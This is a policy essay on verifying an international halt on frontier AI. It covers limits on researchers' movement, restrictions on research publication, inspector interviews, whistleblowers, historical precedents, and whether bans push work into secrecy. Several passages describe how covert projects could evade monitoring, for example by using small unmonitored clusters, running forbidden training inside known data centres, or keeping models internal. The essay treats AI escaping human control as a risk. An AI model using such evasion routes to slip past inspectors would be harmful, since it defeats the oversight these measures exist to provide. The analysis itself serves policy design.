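Refusing entry to foreigners stops them from learning inside the bloc but leaves them free to work elsewhere. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. CSET estimated that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. Some of them would have taken skills back to China. But most of the leading Chinese researchers in Carnegie's sample stayed in the United States, so a broad visa ban would probably deprive the United States of more future employees than it would China.

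Limits on work visas can have a similar effect. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals that could not get enough H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers, hired more people at their foreign affiliates, especially in Canada, India and China. These companies still control their staff abroad, but American export officers then have to track work done in another country.

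Security investigations can drive away researchers who are already in the country. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated researchers for hidden links to China. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

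Far fewer actually left. Gordon cites a count of more than 1,400 Chinese academics who gave up American affiliations in 2021, 22% more than the year before. That is an increase of roughly 250 people across all fields, and the pandemic may explain part of it. But even a small number matters if it includes someone who could start a laboratory, and these departures work against a policy meant to keep knowledge from reaching China.

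*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS, who expects students and mid-career engineers to find it harder to cross borders, while founders and elite researchers may still have the contacts and money to do so. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. China's travel approvals could produce nearly the opposite pattern, since they apply to the elite and leave most junior engineers free to travel.

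### Paying more than a rival

A government can also try to make people want to stay. A halt would leave many of a bloc's own researchers without their usual work, so an outsider could hire them for less than it can today. The bloc could prevent this by paying them to do something else, such as safety research or work on permitted models. Paying 2,000 people $2 million a year each would cost $4 billion a year, about a third of the cost of the chips that Epoch AI thinks were smuggled into China. The number of people and the pay are both guesses, and the pay could be too low for the few people an outsider wants most.

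The programmes that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research in the 1990s are a precedent. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about 20% would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to consider it. The survey recorded only what scientists said they might do, and poverty was a bigger factor for them than it would be for AI researchers. But the results suggest that a modest payment can keep some people away from a dangerous employer.

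Money has less effect on people who want to build the technology for reasons other than pay. A researcher who believes superintelligence would cure diseases, or who enjoys working at the frontier, may take a pay cut to join the only project still allowed to build it. To stop such people from joining, the bloc would also need something like the US-persons rule.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

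Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) offers the best historical estimate of how much losing people matters compared with losing equipment. Waldinger tracked physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from 1933, and Allied bombs destroyed university buildings during the Second World War. Some departments lost many scientists but few buildings, while others lost mostly buildings.

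Waldinger could treat both losses as largely unrelated to how a department would otherwise have developed, because the dismissals depended on ancestry and politics, and the damage depended on which cities the Allies attacked and where their inaccurate bombs fell. If weaker departments had been more likely to suffer, comparing departments in this way would have been misleading. He measured output by publications in leading journals and citations to them.

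| A loss of 10% of a department's | Short-run fall in output | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
| Buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Output recovered |

In the short run, losing scientists did about four times as much harm to departments as losing the same share of buildings. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals began. Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing ordinary ones because stars attract other good researchers.

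There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI, even though they seem to suggest that a bloc should worry more about people than about chips. A mathematician in 1944 could work without a building, but nobody can train a frontier model without chips. Bombed departments recovered because Germany rebuilt them after the war, whereas a bloc would keep refusing chips for as long as its controls lasted. The study also compares departments with each other and does not estimate how much science Germany as a whole lost. Finally, a bloc could rarely remove people from a foreign project and would mostly be preventing new people from joining.

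The size of the possible cut matters as well. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a project's rate of progress is proportional to

compute^0.6 × researchers^0.4

Halving the number of researchers would then slow progress by 24%, while cutting compute by 90% would slow it by 75%. If the exponents are swapped so that researchers matter more than compute, the slowdowns become 34% and 60%. Chip controls look more powerful in both cases, because a bloc is more likely to be able to cut an outsider's compute by 90% than to take away half its researchers.

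The formula doesn't work for a project that has nobody who has managed a large training run. More chips may achieve little for such a team, while hiring one experienced group could completely change its prospects. Waldinger's result for star scientists is more relevant here than his average results, and it supports concentrating on a short list of people, as Beijing seems to be doing.

The dismissals also helped the countries that took the scientists in. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that American patenting rose by 31% in the chemical fields where émigrés from Germany had worked. A bloc that attracts the best researchers from a country outside it also gains their skills, which is fine if it employs them on permitted work. But if a member with a military exemption puts them on its own secret project, the danger has only moved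 from the outside country to that member.

### The right to leave

Restricting researchers interferes with people's lives much more than restricting chips does. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law where national security or a few other aims make it necessary. The United States has ratified the covenant, but China has only signed it.

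A narrow, published ban on helping with one kind of foreign project could probably meet that standard if it included a licence process and a right of appeal. It would still seriously restrict someone whose only marketable skill is training large models. Secret lists, unlimited exit bans and restrictions on children are much harder to defend. Prior reports that the US State Department has warned travellers that China uses exit bans without a fair and transparent legal process. Democracies would find it hard to criticise these practices if they copied them, and their courts might not allow such measures.

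This limits what a bloc of democracies and authoritarian states could do together. China could keep its researchers at home, while the United States would have to rely on penalties for specific work and on attractive jobs. American researchers could therefore leave for a third country more easily than Chinese ones, and Beijing might reasonably object that the bloc was losing researchers from the United States.

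### Replacements and early departures

Few people have advanced AI skills at any one time, but a country can train more. According to InternetUA, much of China's AI elite developed its expertise after ChatGPT appeared, mostly inside Chinese technology companies and startups. If so, this took less than four years. China had many good engineers and enough chips for them to practise on, and a smaller country would need longer. A shortage of compute would also slow the training of new engineers, who learn to manage large training runs by doing it. This is a reason to combine limits on people with limits on chips, because each stays effective for longer with the other in place.

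Critics of China's approach think it will drive away people who would otherwise have stayed. Prior quotes the economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero, who argues that restricting skilled workers will do more damage than tightening capital flows, partly because a process engineer "who cannot board a plane" is hard to replace. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, warns that the controls could erode confidence and speed up capital flight. According to summaries by InternetUA and 黃, Bloomberg's report suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad early in their careers, before they are important enough to restrict.

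A ban on senior engineers leaving the country could cancel its own benefit if fear of it makes more beginners leave. Suppose that 1,000 engineers enter the field each year, and that without restrictions 30 leave the country early in their careers and 100 leave later as senior staff. If the government stops all the senior departures but fear of the ban raises early departures to 130, just as many people leave as before. The country does better at first because it keeps its experienced engineers, but after several years the 100 extra beginners who left have become experienced elsewhere, and the ban gives them a good reason not to return.

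No published figures yet show whether early departures from China have risen. A bloc considering similar limits would face the same risk as soon as it announced them, because researchers could use a long notice period to emigrate, just as chip buyers would use one to stockpile. Researchers who had already signed contracts for well-paid permitted work would have less reason to leave, so the bloc should have its offers ready before it announces the ban.

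## Can the research itself be restricted?

A researcher who stays inside the bloc can still make its limits obsolete by publishing a method that needs far less compute. Finke therefore doesn't expect a cap on training compute to pause AI by itself, and Barnett expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think a halt would fail without it. If research were unrestricted, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it worked. Another discovery as large as the transformer could also come without warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An approach unlike today's might need very little compute.

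Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that a legal ban would reduce effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, a 100-fold gain in efficiency that takes two years at Epoch AI's central rate would take 20 years at a tenth of the effort. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers at competing companies now duplicate much of each other's work and the people willing to break the law might be unusually committed. But even half of that delay would keep a compute limit effective for much longer.

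### What the draft agreement would restrict

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that work outside monitored data centres, and advances in AI chip design and manufacturing. They include chip design because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

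An international technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, and could later move the boundary between the two. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, so a company could not escape the rules by hiring someone in one country to operate chips in another. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

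Scher's 2026 proposal leaves open exactly which research to ban and examines how governments could check compliance. The closest monitoring would apply to "high-risk" organisations and people, those with the skills and resources to do the banned research or whose permitted work resembles it. OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify, and would probably have to declare themselves to inspectors and accept monitoring.

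American bills have so far concentrated on AI systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or get around a ban on superintelligence, and compares this to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that a bill planned by Congressman Ro Khanna would ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. Judging by their summaries, neither bill would clearly stop a professor from publishing a better training method.

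### A cheaper way to train everything

Suppose a hospital research group is training a model to detect tumours and finds a procedure that halves the compute needed to train any neural network. The group's purpose is permitted, but its discovery would also help someone secretly training a general-purpose model. A rule therefore has to specify whether purpose or effect matters. The draft uses effect, since it permits applied research only if the research does not advance general abilities.

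Regulators then have to decide how large a reduction in compute is too large. The draft restricts methods that "dramatically" reduce the compute needed, and halving it may not qualify. But three discoveries that each halved it would together reduce it eightfold, which is more than the transformer did. Regulators who judged each paper separately could approve all three, so they would need to keep a running total of the reductions.

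They would also have to judge the method before anyone knew how well it worked on large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of some methods depends heavily on scale, and the experiment needed to find out might be illegal. The draft provides for secure reporting of accidental discoveries, but it must also specify whether the hospital may keep using one. Treating the method as controlled research seems most sensible. The hospital could then use it under monitoring without publishing it, although a method that fits in a few lines of code would be hard to keep secret.

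### Safety research that makes a model more capable

Suppose a safety team trains a model to check its own reasoning for false statements. The model then makes half as many false statements, but it also improves at mathematics about as much as it would have with 50% more training compute.

Article VIII of the draft, which defines restricted research, lists medicine, materials science and robotics among the permitted fields but does not mention safety. The study's legality would therefore depend on whether the improvement in mathematics counts as a material step towards superintelligence. A blanket exemption for safety would encourage companies to relabel their ordinary research as safety work. Without an exemption, the agreement could forbid the safety research that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

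Regulators could measure the side effect in compute. They could, for example, approve any safety method that improves a model no more than 20% extra training compute would, and treat any method that exceeds this limit as controlled. They would also have to decide which results the team could share. The team could probably publish its test for false statements safely and give the training method only to inspectors and approved safety groups.

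### Interviews, job records and whistleblowers

Scher lists 28 measures for preventing or detecting banned research. One is interviews, in which inspectors would ask researchers whether they had done restricted work since the rules took effect. Under the 2025 draft, the United States and China would conduct these interviews, and the researcher's home government could supervise to prevent misconduct. A determined liar could pass one interview, and Scher notes that polygraphs are not proven reliable for screening. Interviews would be more useful if inspectors compared the answers with those of colleagues and with the organisation's records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs.

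Governments would also monitor where people with relevant skills work. If several engineers left a known AI company for an obscure employer, investigators could check financial records for signs of chip rentals or further hiring. High-risk groups would submit their results for review before publication, and analysts would search published papers for banned work. Nuclear inspectors already search scientific literature this way.

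Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find covert projects. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But asylum is less useful to people who cannot leave their country, and China now requires some AI executives' families to get official approval to travel. These measures would probably work much better on a company that mostly obeys the law than on a secret government project.

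The early stages of research are especially hard to detect. Scher cites Barnett, who studied how much compute developers needed to invent the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods took fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s could do that many operations in a day and a half at the speed the draft assumes, and the draft allows clusters twice that size outside monitored facilities.

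Using a discovery at scale would be riskier. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. Someone who had invented a method in secret would therefore have to reveal it or find a large hidden cluster.

### How earlier restrictions worked

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous research before, with mixed results:

| Precedent | What it controlled | Result |
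|---|---|---|
| American nuclear secrecy, from 1946 | Information about weapons and the material for them | The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Weapons, certain chemicals and the plants that make them | Members had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Pause on some gene-splicing experiments, 1974–75 | A short list of experiments | Scientists largely complied, and safety guidelines replaced the pause |
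| Call to hold off on gene-edited babies, 2015 | One medical use of gene editing | A Chinese scientist announced the first such babies in 2018 |

Nuclear secrecy is the closest match for a ban on sharing training methods. Under the American "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the doctrine violates free speech. Physical controls reinforced the secrecy, because a bomb design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips play a similar role in AI, but many training ideas need only a few chips.

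The chemical weapons treaty shows what inspectors can do when they have something physical to count. It allows research into protection against chemical weapons, so inspectors don't have to police a whole science. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none ever has. Scher and colleagues copied this power into their draft but made it harder to use, because either the United States or China could block an inspection. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it.

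The gene-splicing pause worked without inspectors. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, the scientists themselves agreed on which experiments were still too dangerous. But the field was small, the list was short, and everyone expected to resume work soon. Under an AI halt, thousands of people would have to give up highly paid work, perhaps for decades. The gene-edited babies are a more worrying precedent, because one scientist with a small team broke the norm.

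### How many people can advance the frontier?

Checking researchers individually is practical only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimated several groups:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | An Amazon research head would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 2,708 names credited on six models, plus an allowance for other companies |
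| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of leading chip companies | 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students on a popular course |

In his later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure for researchers relevant to the frontier.

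The contributor lists are a crude measure because companies differ in whom they credit. Google named 1,135 people for Gemini 1.5, while Moonshot AI named 168 for Kimi K2. The smaller number may be more useful to a bloc as a rough estimate of how few people a serious project needs. Just 3% of the 5,000 company staff would fill a team of 150.

The number of inspectors the bloc needs depends on which group it interviews. Suppose two inspectors spend a day on each researcher twice a year, and an inspector works 220 days a year. Covering 5,000 people would take about 90 inspectors, covering 70,000 would take nearly 1,300, and covering the eight million users of the model-sharing site would take about 145,000. Interviews are therefore feasible for company staff and conference regulars, but not for everyone who might contribute a useful idea.

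### Can AI replace the missing researchers?

Monitoring a few thousand people makes sense only if research depends on them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI models can decide what experiments to run and what to conclude from them, which is one of the more demanding parts of the job.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The AI being tested designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coding agent and time limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the AI was compared with the best human attempt.

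The main measure is

efficiency = chip time the expert needed ÷ chip time the AI needed to reach the same score

If the expert needed 20 hours and the AI needed 10, the AI's efficiency would be 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

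The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration, so the recent gains came mainly from reaching good results sooner. The estimate for any one model is also uncertain, because there were only eight tasks and results varied greatly between them.

*TasteVal* leaves out choosing which problem to work on, coordinating with other researchers, and running experiments on large clusters. Its tasks also come with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks were too few to establish the drop statistically. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

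None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the scientific literature. None of the human submissions did either, so this result is little help in judging whether AI is less inventive than experts. It may simply be hard to invent something in 40 hours of chip time.

One chip is far less than the clusters that frontier companies use, but it is a realistic amount of compute for a small hidden project. *TasteVal* is therefore directly relevant to the kind of research that inspectors would find hardest to detect.

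Frontier companies still rely on people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 and was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

If Jaffe and Sherburn are right, limits on people could keep slowing AI research until AI can do nearly all of it. They put their results into an economic model of that research to see when progress would sustain itself. With full automation, progress sustained itself under most of the assumptions they considered plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, it did so only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and never when experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

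### From people back to chips and models

After that point, interviews and job records would be of little use. An AI system can't be tracked through job changes or a family's move abroad, and a project with fewer people has fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher expects that most AI research would then require only compute. Control over research would depend on who can run a capable model and on which chips.

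AI companies could refuse requests for help with banned research, much as they try to block requests about biological weapons. Scher thinks companies could easily add another forbidden subject to their filters, but would find it very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that every request goes through those filters. Another option is to make chips run only approved models. The nearest precedent, software meant to stop people copying films and music, has a poor record.

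Governments could also prevent developers from training models that are good at AI research. Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of the training data and requiring low scores on research tests. These limits would come too late for models whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3.

A hidden project using Kimi K3 would still need chips. One copy would fill the largest unmonitored cluster the draft allows, leaving no chips for the experiments it designs. The project would have to alternate between running the model and running its experiments, or use a smaller model. A government with thousands of hidden chips would not have this problem, so automating research makes it even more important to find large undeclared clusters. Automation also helps regulators in one way, because monitoring machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

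### Academic freedom and the cost to safety

A ban on publishing and teaching certain ideas restricts speech as well as dangerous experiments. Because the technical body could change its categories, a doctoral student might not know whether a thesis would still be legal when finished. Many students would avoid the whole area, including the permitted parts. Scher warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Some of the measures are very intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure offices where personal phones are forbidden.

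Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit abuse through narrow rules, transparency and joint international control. This is a strong reply for someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive soon, but someone who doubts that would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger. The bloc could reduce the uncertainty by answering researchers' questions quickly, publishing its reasons and allowing appeals.

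The other major drawback is the harm to safety research. Many safety researchers work at the companies that would be monitored most closely, and their work often requires training or modifying capable models. Some people hope that advanced AI will do much of this research, and a halt to capabilities work would delay that. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI in this way an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help may not be trustworthy.

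A research ban broad enough to stop safety work could also make an agreement collapse sooner. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries in which growing compute makes secret cheating faster over time. In the main example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they do safety research that both sides match and can verify. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but governments would have more reason to continue a pause that was producing useful results.

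## Would a ban push risky work into secrecy or into other countries?

Many opponents of AI rules argue that a ban would move dangerous work instead of stopping it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticises this argument, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with little oversight, and industry testimony about founders leaving for the United States or Dubai. Developers might also stay and hide the work.

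A ban would push risky work into secrecy or into other countries only if somebody still wanted the work done. The chips, people and money would also have to be available somewhere the ban doesn't reach, and the people involved would have to prefer evading the rules to obeying them.

Governments that seek military power would almost certainly still want advanced AI after a ban. Commercial demand would probably shrink, because companies in the bloc could not legally buy the resulting systems and could keep using today's models. The inputs are becoming easier to find abroad. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth, so a developer that leaves a strict country may not find a powerful country without AI rules.

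Among AI developers, ordinary staff seem the least likely to prefer evading a ban. In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That number equals about a quarter of the 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimated at leading companies, though some who signed may not be technical. But asking for the option to slow down doesn't commit them to obeying a ban, and a covert project might need only a couple of hundred willing people.

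### Stop, adapt, move or hide

A developer facing a ban has four broad options:

| Response | More likely when |
|---|---|
| Stop | The work needs scarce inputs that the bloc controls, and other jobs pay well |
| Comply in an altered form | A permitted version of the work keeps most of its value |
| Move openly | Another state welcomes the work, and the people and equipment can get there |
| Continue in secret | The forbidden work looks like permitted work, and few people need to know about it |

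Whether a rule pushes AI work into secrecy or abroad depends heavily on how strict it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guessed that the safety tests in some proposed American rules would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million, compared with $25–75 billion to train GPT-6. A company would be unlikely to move abroad to save at most 0.1% of its training budget. A ban on frontier training would stop the whole project, so companies' tolerance of mild rules is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban.

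### Stem cell research after 2001

A US policy on stem cell research provides something close to an experiment on this question. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. The government could fund work on existing cell lines but not on new ones. This was much milder than a ban, because states, companies and charities could still fund any of this research.

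Scientists who used private money for new cell lines had to keep that work separate from their federally funded research, which made the work awkward. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his effort in the field because the arrangements took so much time and money.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much the policy hurt American research. It counted the yearly citations to 16 important stem cell papers published before the policy, as a measure of follow-on research. For comparison, it did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. American scientists made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the policy did not affect RNA interference, and scientists could not easily switch from one field to the other.

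Suppose the ratio of American to foreign follow-on papers fell by 40% for stem cells and stayed the same for RNA interference. The 40% fall would then count as the effect of the policy and the uncertainty around it. If the ratio had fallen equally in both fields, the cause would more likely be something general, such as the growth of science in other countries.

| Period | American stem cell research, compared with the expected level |
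|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

Over the whole period the shortfall was 35–40%. American institutions recovered only partly, except for leading universities, which recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Collaboration with foreign colleagues also helped. The number of papers Americans wrote with them fell in 2001 but kept up with foreign research after that.

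These estimates compare the United States with other countries, so they can't separate American work that stopped from work that moved abroad. The estimates also depend on the comparison group. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison group, they found a clear American shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because laboratories could switch between the two kinds of stem cell research. But if American scientists had switched to the unrestricted kind, the shortfall should have looked larger.

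Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications directly and found no significant overall effect after a brief lag. Americans contributed to 34% of embryonic stem cell papers up to 2010, the same as their share of RNA interference papers. State funding replaced some of the missing federal money, and research became concentrated in a few states, especially California.

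Countries with tighter restrictions, typically including legal bans, did much worse. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues put in this group, including Germany, Italy and Japan, together produced 25% of RNA interference papers but only 11% of embryonic stem cell papers. The 34 countries with permissive rules produced 37% and 54%, respectively. Some of this difference may reflect public attitudes rather than law. Still, the pattern suggests that a funding limit mostly made scientists look for other money, whereas a ban considerably reduced the work inside a country and left more of it to others.

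Researchers in China, India and Brazil also told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field. A ban on frontier AI could likewise persuade countries outside it that the time was right to invest.

Frontier training would be much harder to move than stem cell research. Fifty million dollars was enough to start a stem cell institute, but it would buy fewer than 3,000 smuggled chips at the price in the Supermicro case. The bloc would also forbid private funding, which was mainly how leading American universities recovered. The stem cell case is a better guide to research on training methods, much of which needs only a few chips.

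### The gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, carried out forbidden work in secret. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born in October 2018. According to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019), Chinese investigators found that he had forged ethics documents and substituted healthy people's blood-test results for those of his volunteers. His university dismissed him, and NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies* reports that he went to prison for three years.

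Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) describes a list, compiled by He Jiankui's publicist, of about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. Some tried to talk him out of it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello told him he was risking the child's health, but also asked not to be kept informed. The project became public only after the twins were born, when a reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found a description that He had posted in an official Chinese registry of clinical trials.

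This gives a bloc only limited reassurance, because the experiment was exposed too late to stop it, and He Jiankui had always planned to announce his results. A team that wanted to use a forbidden AI model privately would have no reason to register it. He's work was also easier to hide because it resembled ordinary fertility treatment. Forbidden AI training would be similarly easy to hide, because it uses the same chips as permitted work.

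He also considered moving, and in 2017 asked a business contact to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand, where the rules might be friendlier. American startups now seem to be considering similar moves. The reporter Katherine Long told the Californian broadcaster KQED that an embryo-editing company called Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it is doing only preclinical research. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that another startup, Bootstrap Bio, may plan human trials in Honduras. Moving a 100,000-chip cluster abroad would be harder than moving a small laboratory and a few specialists.

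### What isolation costs

Even a project that successfully moves or hides would lose contact with other researchers. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the First World War to measure how much such isolation matters. The war split most of the scientific world into the Allied countries and the Central Powers led by Germany. Afterwards, Allied scientists boycotted German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

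The separation was severe. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard after publication before the war, and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914 and only seven from 1915 to 1918.

Iaria and colleagues first examined citations in 160 leading journals. Compared with work from home, the share of citations to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85%. Scientists probably did not know about this newer research. If they had left it out for political reasons, they should also have cited less of the enemy's work from before the war, but citations to that work showed no such disproportionate fall.

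The next step was to estimate how losing this knowledge affected their output. Before 1914, some fields in a country had relied heavily on foreign discoveries, while others had relied more on domestic ones. American biochemists, for instance, depended more than American biologists on the best research from the other camp. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so a difference in their output is more likely to come from losing access to foreign research.

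After 1914, American biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists' output. Scientists who relied on foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. Losing the most-cited 1% of foreign research did at least twice as much harm as losing the top 3%. The number of papers published fell by far the most among the most productive scientists. The result held when the researchers excluded chemists, so chemists' war work does not seem to explain it.

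If an isolated AI project did research 30% more slowly, it would need almost three years to do two years' work. That delay would be useful to a bloc, but a chip shortage could easily cause a longer one. The historical figure may also be too high for AI, because an isolated team today can download published papers in seconds. Iaria and colleagues point out that the main difficulty in reaching the frontier is now picking out the important research from millions of papers. Experienced colleagues help with that and also know which ideas failed.

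Other losses have no close equivalent in the 1914 study. Without customers, a project loses revenue and reports of faults. A government can replace the revenue, but it would struggle to replace thousands of outside users who try things the developers never thought of. If the project also loses its suppliers, it may have to repair chips and networking equipment itself.

### Are isolated projects more dangerous?

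Losing outside review could make an isolated project less safe as well as slower. Independent testers can find dangerous behaviour that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often fix problems once the public can see them, and that this pressure is missing when AI is used only inside a company. A covert team also has a reason to hurry, because inspectors might find it. Its leaders may hide the overall plan from the staff best placed to notice a danger.

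Little direct evidence shows how large this effect is. The study of wartime science measured output, not accidents. He Jiankui's experiment fits the argument, since he avoided proper ethical review and ignored warnings. But someone willing to ignore warnings is more likely to break a ban. Covert projects could therefore be more reckless than legal ones even if secrecy itself did no harm. Legalising the work would not make the people running them careful.

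A bloc can reply that there would be fewer such projects and that they would be much smaller. As a rough approximation,

total risk = number of projects × chance each builds a dangerous system × chance that system causes a disaster

With some invented numbers, the comparison might be:

| | Projects | Chance of a dangerous system | Chance it causes a disaster | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, all projects legal | 5 | 80% | 2% | 8% |
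| Ban, some projects hidden | 2 | 20% | 10% | 4% |

Each dangerous system in a hidden project is five times as likely to cause a disaster as a legal one, but the ban still halves the total risk. The ban would increase the risk only if hidden systems were more than ten times as dangerous as legal ones, or if hidden projects had more than a 40% chance of succeeding. Better training methods make hidden projects more likely to succeed each year, so this defence of a ban is weakening.

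The reply also depends on the type of harm. A shortage of chips limits how much automated hacking or research a hidden project can do, but a single copy of a model might be enough to help someone make a biological weapon. The risk from AI that could escape human control depends mainly on whether a small project can build it at all.

I think the argument about safety supports giving researchers a legal way to report dangerous work and get help, perhaps with immunity for those who come forward early. But it is a weak reason to avoid a ban, unless hidden projects could nearly match the legal ones.

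### Secrecy inside a company

A company can do forbidden work in a data centre that everyone already knows about, and the building would look no different from outside. Running at 35% of peak speed, a twentieth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than ten hours.

Present rules may encourage companies to keep powerful systems to themselves. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that most obligations apply when a company releases a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reports that companies already use systems internally, sometimes long before release, and may have strong reasons never to release their best ones. A company might gain more from using a model to speed up its own AI research than from selling subscriptions to it. A bloc that banned only the release of dangerous models would give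 companies another reason to use them privately. A limit on training avoids this problem because it applies earlier, provided inspectors can see how companies use their chips.

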